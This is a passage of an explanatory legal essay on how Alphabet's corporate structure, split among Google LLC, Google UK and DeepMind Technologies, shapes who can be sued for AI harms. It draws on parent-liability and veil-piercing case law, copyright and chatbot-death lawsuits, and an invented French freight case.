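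Vedanta had published reports in which it accepted responsibility for environmental standards across the group. The court said a parent might owe a duty if it tells the public that it supervises its subsidiaries, even if it doesn't. A claimant could use the promises that "Google" makes in the *Frontier Safety Framework* as evidence that Google LLC supervises safety testing, whichever company employs the testers.

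In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 Nigerians sued Shell's British parent company over oil spills. The Court of Appeal had stopped the case, partly because it thought the parent had only set general policies. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It noted that Shell organised its management by lines of business rather than by company, and that internal documents might show who really ran the Nigerian operation. Google DeepMind is also organised by line of business rather than by company.

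Both rulings decided only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. Both cases concerned physical damage to land and water, whereas English negligence law rarely compensates people who have only lost money. That would be a serious obstacle for a business that lost money because of faulty software, even if it could prove that the parent was in charge.

### When the parent runs the harmful operation

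American law takes a similar approach. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. Under a federal statute, whoever "operated" the plant had to help pay for the clean-up. The Supreme Court held that a parent company is an operator if it manages the plant itself, particularly the work that causes the pollution, but not merely because it controls the subsidiary that owns the plant.

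Many executives hold posts in both a parent and its subsidiary. In *Bestfoods*, the court said that judges should normally presume that such people act for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its business. But the parent had an environmental manager who held no post in the subsidiary and had played a conspicuous part in handling pollution at the plant. Because he could only have been acting for the parent, the court sent the case back for a lower court to examine his role.

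*Bestfoods* concerned one environmental statute, but other American courts have borrowed its reasoning, which suggests that Alphabet is hard to hold liable. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so a court would probably presume that he acts for Google when he makes decisions about Gemini. It is easier to hold Google LLC liable for the work of its subsidiary DeepMind Technologies. If a Google LLC manager with no post in the British company directs its research, that looks like Google LLC's own conduct. Google could reply that the directors of DeepMind Technologies had delegated the work to that manager, who was therefore acting for the subsidiary.

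### Piercing the corporate veil

A claimant who can't show that the parent did anything wrong can still ask the court to make it pay the subsidiary's debts. Courts call this piercing the corporate veil and rarely do it.

In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorcing wife wanted houses that belonged to her husband's companies. The UK Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil, but she got the houses anyway because the court found that the companies held them on trust for her husband. Lord Sumption said that a court can pierce the veil only when someone already has a legal obligation and deliberately uses a company they control to evade it. A group can therefore set up a subsidiary to carry the risk of future lawsuits. The Court of Appeal had already accepted this in *Adams v Cape* (1990), when it refused to make an asbestos company answer for its American subsidiary.

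Delaware's test is looser but still hard to meet. The claimant must show that the parent and subsidiary operated as a single economic entity and that treating them as separate would be unjust. Judges consider whether the subsidiary had enough money for its business, kept proper records and held its own meetings, and whether the parent drained its funds. In *Wallace v. Wood* (1999), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that the company must be a sham that exists only as a vehicle for fraud. The injustice must also come from misuse of the company itself, so an unpaid debt isn't enough.

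Courts usually apply the law of the place where the company was formed. Someone who wanted Google LLC to pay DeepMind Technologies' debts would therefore need to meet the English test, while Delaware law would govern an attempt to make Alphabet pay Google LLC's debts. Both attempts would probably fail today. DeepMind Technologies has audited accounts, its own directors, and more assets than debts. There is no sign that Google created it to escape an obligation, since it existed for more than three years before Google bought it.

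### The Royal Free patients

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records for Streams, the hospital alert app DeepMind was building. The trust's first agreement was with Google UK Limited, not DeepMind.

In 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner found that the hospital had broken data protection law, partly because it hadn't told patients enough about how it would use their records. The commissioner took action against the hospital rather than DeepMind. Under data protection law, the hospital decided what the records were for, and DeepMind handled them on its behalf.

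Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued both Google UK and DeepMind Technologies for misuse of private information. He represented about 1.6 million people, according to Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024). The claim covered the use of patient records for safety testing of the app (5 Essex Chambers, *End of the road for representative information law claims*, 2025).

The companies won without a trial. Mrs Justice Heather Williams dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024, according to BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025). In this kind of action, one person sues on behalf of a group, so every member needs a valid claim based on the facts they all share. Some patients' records contained very little, and some patients had spoken publicly about their treatment, so the minimum that every member could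 claim was nothing.

The judges didn't have to decide how responsibility was divided between Google UK and DeepMind Technologies. A patient with a strong individual case could have sued alone, but the cost would probably have exceeded any damages.

Prismall sued after the Streams team had moved from DeepMind to Google. The move didn't end DeepMind Technologies' liability for its earlier conduct, because a company remains responsible for what it did even after its staff and contracts have gone elsewhere. But a transfer can make a claim harder to pursue if the records and the people who remember the events are now at another company.

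### Copyright suits over Gemini

In July 2023, a group that included writers sued Alphabet, Google LLC and "Google DeepMind" for using their work to train AI. They later dropped Alphabet and Google DeepMind, according to Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet*. Google DeepMind was a poor choice of defendant because a business unit can't pay a judgment.

The case later merged with a suit by visual artists, and the combined complaint named Alphabet again. The claimants accused Google LLC of copying their work and said Alphabet was vicariously liable because it could have stopped the copying. Under American copyright law, vicarious liability requires both the right and practical ability to limit the infringement and a direct financial interest in it.

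Judge Eumi Lee dismissed every claim against Alphabet in September 2025. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic Vicarious Liability and AI Alphabet's Exit Highlights Corporate Shields* summarises the reasons. The claimants relied on shared executives, common financial interests and Alphabet's authority over its subsidiary, which are normal features of a corporate group. They didn't allege that Alphabet chose the training data or had the technical means to detect copying. If their argument had succeeded, every parent would have been liable for its subsidiary's infringements. The judge dismissed the claims "with prejudice", so the claimants can't amend and refile them.

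The same argument would be much stronger against Google LLC if DeepMind Technologies had done the copying. Google LLC probably owns most of the computers and employs many of the engineers, so it could find and stop the copying. But the claimants have had no reason to argue this, because they accuse Google LLC itself of copying the works.

The main case continues against Google LLC. The judge also dismissed claims over ten of its models, not including Gemini, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). In October 2026 she still hadn't decided whether the claimants could represent other authors and artists in a class action. Seven textbook authors want to join the case and lead their own group. Google and the existing claimants' lawyers oppose this, and the court has set a hearing for 6 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google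 and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

Other claimants have sued Google LLC from the start. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued it and five other AI companies in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports. A judge has since told the writers to sue each company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

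Three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued only Google LLC in New York in July 2026. In Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they call Google DeepMind "Google's AI development division", treating the laboratory's work as Google LLC's own. To show that New York is a proper place to sue a Delaware company headquartered in California, they list Google LLC's three Manhattan offices, its roughly 14,000 employees there, and senior Google DeepMind scientists who work in the city.

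Hachette and Cengage, two of the publishers, first tried to join the case in California. When they withdrew and sued in New York, Judge Lee expressed concern about a new suit "3,000 miles away", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. The article predicts that Google will ask to transfer the New York suit to her court.

In Europe, claimants may have reason to sue Google Ireland instead, which provided Google's chatbot to European users. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued it over chatbot answers that allegedly reproduced the publisher's articles. In 2025 a court in Budapest referred questions about the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

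### Why the place of training matters

Copyright law is national. If Google's computers in Iowa copy a British novel, American law applies, and Google can argue that the copying was "fair use", a flexible exception. If the computers are in Britain, British law applies, and its exception for analysing text and data covers only non-commercial research.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, faced this problem when it sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, accusing it of copying millions of its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial in London because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in Britain.

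Getty also argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. She accepted that an intangible object could be an "infringing copy", but found that the model's weights didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks.

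The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. A reversal would help British authors, who could then object to the distribution of a model in Britain wherever a company had trained it. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that a model that had memorised the lyrics did contain copies of them. The courts examined different models and evidence, but their rulings are hard to reconcile completely.

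A British author who wants to sue over Gemini under British law needs evidence of copying in Britain. If a researcher in London sent an instruction to computers in Iowa, that probably isn't enough, because the copying happens in Iowa. Evidence that a researcher had saved a collection of books on a computer in London would be much stronger, and could make Google UK or DeepMind Technologies a defendant.

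The author could also sue a British company in London for copying in Iowa, but the judge would have to apply American law, including fair use. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a dispute over Star Wars helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can hear claims for infringing American copyright if they have jurisdiction over the defendant.

Getty also ran into a jurisdiction problem when it sued Stability in Delaware in 2023. Stability objected that the court had no power over its British company. In 2025 Getty dropped that suit and filed a new one in California.

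### Chatbot deaths

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and its two founders, as well as Google LLC and Alphabet. Character Technologies wasn't a Google subsidiary. Its founders had developed chatbots at Google, left to start the company, and returned in 2024 when Google paid to license its technology in a deal reported at $2.7 billion.

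Garcia dropped Alphabet at a hearing in April 2025 but kept the right to sue it later. The following month, a judge allowed most of her case to proceed against Google LLC. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) accepts two ways in which Google might be liable:

- **As the maker of a component:** Google allegedly built the underlying model and helped to integrate it into the app. Publishing similar research that others could use would not have been enough.
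- **For aiding a wrong:** Google allegedly knew from its own employees' research that the technology was dangerous, and provided computing services tailored to the company's needs.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson responded, "Google and Character.AI are entirely separate." They were separately owned, but neither of Garcia's theories depended on ownership. The same theories could apply inside the group if Google Ireland sold a dangerous product. A claimant could try to hold Google LLC liable for the model in that product without showing that one company controlled the other.

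Garcia did need to overcome Character Technologies' separate legal status to reach its founders, who argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. She argued that the company was their alter ego. Florida's test requires the owners to have dominated the company, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so. The judge gave her 90 days to look for evidence before the founders could raise the objection again.

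In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. In February, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, still listed the Florida case and a similar one in Texas as active. A settlement would not decide whether Google was liable.

Another family has sued over Google's own chatbot, alleging that Gemini persuaded a 36-year-old man to kill himself, according to Public Citizen's *New Lawsuit Against Google Over Suicide Underscores Deadly Danger of AI Chatbots*. The advocacy group refers to the defendant only as "Google", but Google LLC is the natural company to sue because it supplies the Gemini app to American users. The family doesn't need Garcia's theories about components and assistance, but still has to prove that the chatbot was defective or Google was careless, and that this caused the death.

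### Suits that ask for an order

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants seek court orders and the return of money, but not damages. They argue that the companies' conduct endangers public health and amounts to a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

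Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names as defendants two companies in the OpenAI group and two in the SpaceX group, but only Google LLC in the Alphabet group. It cites a Google DeepMind paper about dangers that could "permanently destroy humanity" as an admission of risk. To use the paper against Google LLC, the nonprofits that sued must treat the laboratory's statements as Google LLC's own. Google might not dispute this, since Google LLC has signed an agreement with the British government under the laboratory's name.

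The suit is at an early stage, and the nonprofits face harder problems than identifying the right company to sue. They must show that they have lost money or property themselves, and they say they did because they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge to halt a line of research because of harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

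On 1 December 2026, eight American parents sued Google LLC, Alphabet and DeepMind Technologies together in Texas. They want Gemini removed from Google's education products, or switched off until a parent consents. IBTimes UK's *Google Faces Federal Lawsuit as US Parents Seek Gemini AI's Removal* (2026) reports that they are seeking a court order rather than damages. The judge hasn't yet decided whether they can represent other families.

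The parents' lawyers call all three companies "Google" in their announcement of the suit (Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026)), but they may soon have to distinguish between them. DeepMind Technologies has no branches in the United States and sells nothing to schools, so it can object that a Texas court has no jurisdiction over it. The parents would need to connect something the British company did to the harm to American children. Alphabet can argue, as it did successfully in the copyright case, that it is only the parent company.

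Evidence is a better reason than enforcement to sue DeepMind Technologies, the British company, alongside Google LLC, since a party to a lawsuit has to answer questions and produce documents. Adding it as a defendant may not make an injunction more effective. An American federal injunction against Google LLC already binds people who know about it and act together with Google LLC, so it could reach other companies that helped Google LLC disobey.

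### An invented case: a model that fails in France

Lenoir, an imaginary French freight company, buys access to a Gemini model through Google Cloud and lets it manage bookings. The model corrupts the records and their backups, and Lenoir loses €800 million (about £700 million). Google LLC had trained the model on its computers in Iowa. A tester in London, employed by Google UK and lent to DeepMind Technologies, had noticed the fault but carelessly marked it as fixed. Her manager in California, a Google LLC employee, had seen other warnings and approved the release anyway.

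Lenoir's contract is with Google Cloud EMEA, an Irish company, so Lenoir can easily identify whom to sue. But if the contract limits damages to the fees Lenoir paid over the previous year, which were €2 million, Lenoir can recover only 0.25% of its loss unless a court sets the limit aside.

Lenoir will therefore look for a company outside the contract and sue it for negligence. French and English courts would both normally apply French law, because the loss occurred in France. That helps Lenoir, as French courts compensate purely financial losses more readily than English ones. Lenoir can also sue in France, since Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets a French claimant sue a foreign company there.

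Google LLC is the best defendant. It trained the model, and its manager released the model despite the warnings. Lenoir can rely on the company's own carelessness and on its responsibility for the manager, without having to argue about whether a parent is liable for its subsidiary.

Lenoir could sue Google UK, the tester's employer, for the tester's mistake. French law also makes employers liable for their staff, and when one company lends an employee to another, the courts look at which company had the power to give the employee orders. DeepMind Technologies might formally have that power. But if the tester's orders came from the manager in California, the evidence would again point to Google LLC.

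Lenoir would need the rules about parent companies only if it could prove that DeepMind Technologies, but no other company, had done wrong. Under the approach in *Vedanta*, it would argue that Google LLC had supervised the testing. Under *Bestfoods*, it would argue that the manager held no post in DeepMind Technologies and so must have been acting for Google LLC. Neither case would bind a French court, but the same facts would help to show that Google LLC had been at fault. The case against Alphabet would be much weaker unless its own staff had taken part.

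Lenoir would almost certainly fail to pierce the corporate veil. For DeepMind Technologies, English law requires that someone used the company to evade an existing obligation, and Lenoir had no claim against anyone when the company was formed. To hold Alphabet liable for Google LLC's obligations under Delaware law, Lenoir would need evidence of something like fraud.

If Lenoir won only against DeepMind Technologies, it might not recover its full loss. DeepMind Technologies had net assets of £556 million at the end of 2024, about 79% of the loss. Before paying Lenoir, a liquidator would have to collect what other Alphabet companies owed DeepMind Technologies. Lenoir probably couldn't enforce Google LLC's promise to support the company. Alphabet might choose to pay the rest to protect its reputation.

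Lenoir would probably sue Google LLC for the full loss and Google Cloud EMEA for a smaller amount under the contract. A victim could sue more companies if the model had injured a person or destroyed someone's private data. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and when the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. Lenoir couldn't use these rules because they compensate only individuals.

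### Does the structure make any difference?

One view is that all this hardly matters because Google LLC can pay and is usually the right defendant. The American lawsuits support this view. The authors lost Alphabet as a defendant and Garcia dropped it, but both still had a defendant that could pay any plausible award. Lenoir's £700 million is less than Google's businesses take in on an average day. Google LLC also can't easily say that another company built Gemini, because its own name is on the licences, trademarks and British agreement.

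The choice of which company to sue can decide which court hears the case, as well as who pays. A claimant can always sue Google LLC in Delaware, where it was formed, and a man who accuses Google's AI of generating false claims about him has sued it there. In England, DeepMind Technologies and Google UK are easier to sue than Google LLC, but a claimant with a real case against either can ask the court to add Google LLC as a further defendant. The British companies may therefore be worth suing even if nobody expects them to pay.

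The choice also affects how easily the claimant can get evidence. In an American lawsuit, a claimant can question Google LLC's employees in California under oath before the trial. If an important witness works for Google UK in London and won't cooperate, the claimant may need help from an English court, which generally allows narrower questions. Google might produce the witness voluntarily, but it could also use the resulting delay to bargain for a smaller settlement.

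Shareholders can sue Alphabet's directors even though the authors couldn't reach Alphabet itself. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that in November 2026 a shareholder accused the board of ignoring red flags about AI training and the lawsuits it has caused. This is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Delaware law sets a very high standard for such claims. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have had to show that directors made no real attempt to monitor the company or knowingly ignored warnings.

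The two directors of DeepMind Technologies owe their duties to that company. A claim for £700 million could make its insolvency probable, which would require them to consider its creditors' interests under *BTI v Sequana* (2022). If they then paid DeepMind Holdings a large dividend, like the one the company paid in 2023, a liquidator could sue them. Google LLC has far more money, so the same lawsuit wouldn't put its managers in that position.

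The corporate structure matters little to American users seeking damages, at least while Google LLC trains and releases the models itself. It matters more to a British author who needs proof of copying in London, or to a child's parents who want documents from the laboratory. It would matter much more if Alphabet moved the training and release of Gemini to a new subsidiary with little money. A claimant would then have to prove that Google LLC had supervised or run the work, because under *Prest* and *Adams v Cape* a group may set up a company to carry its future risks.
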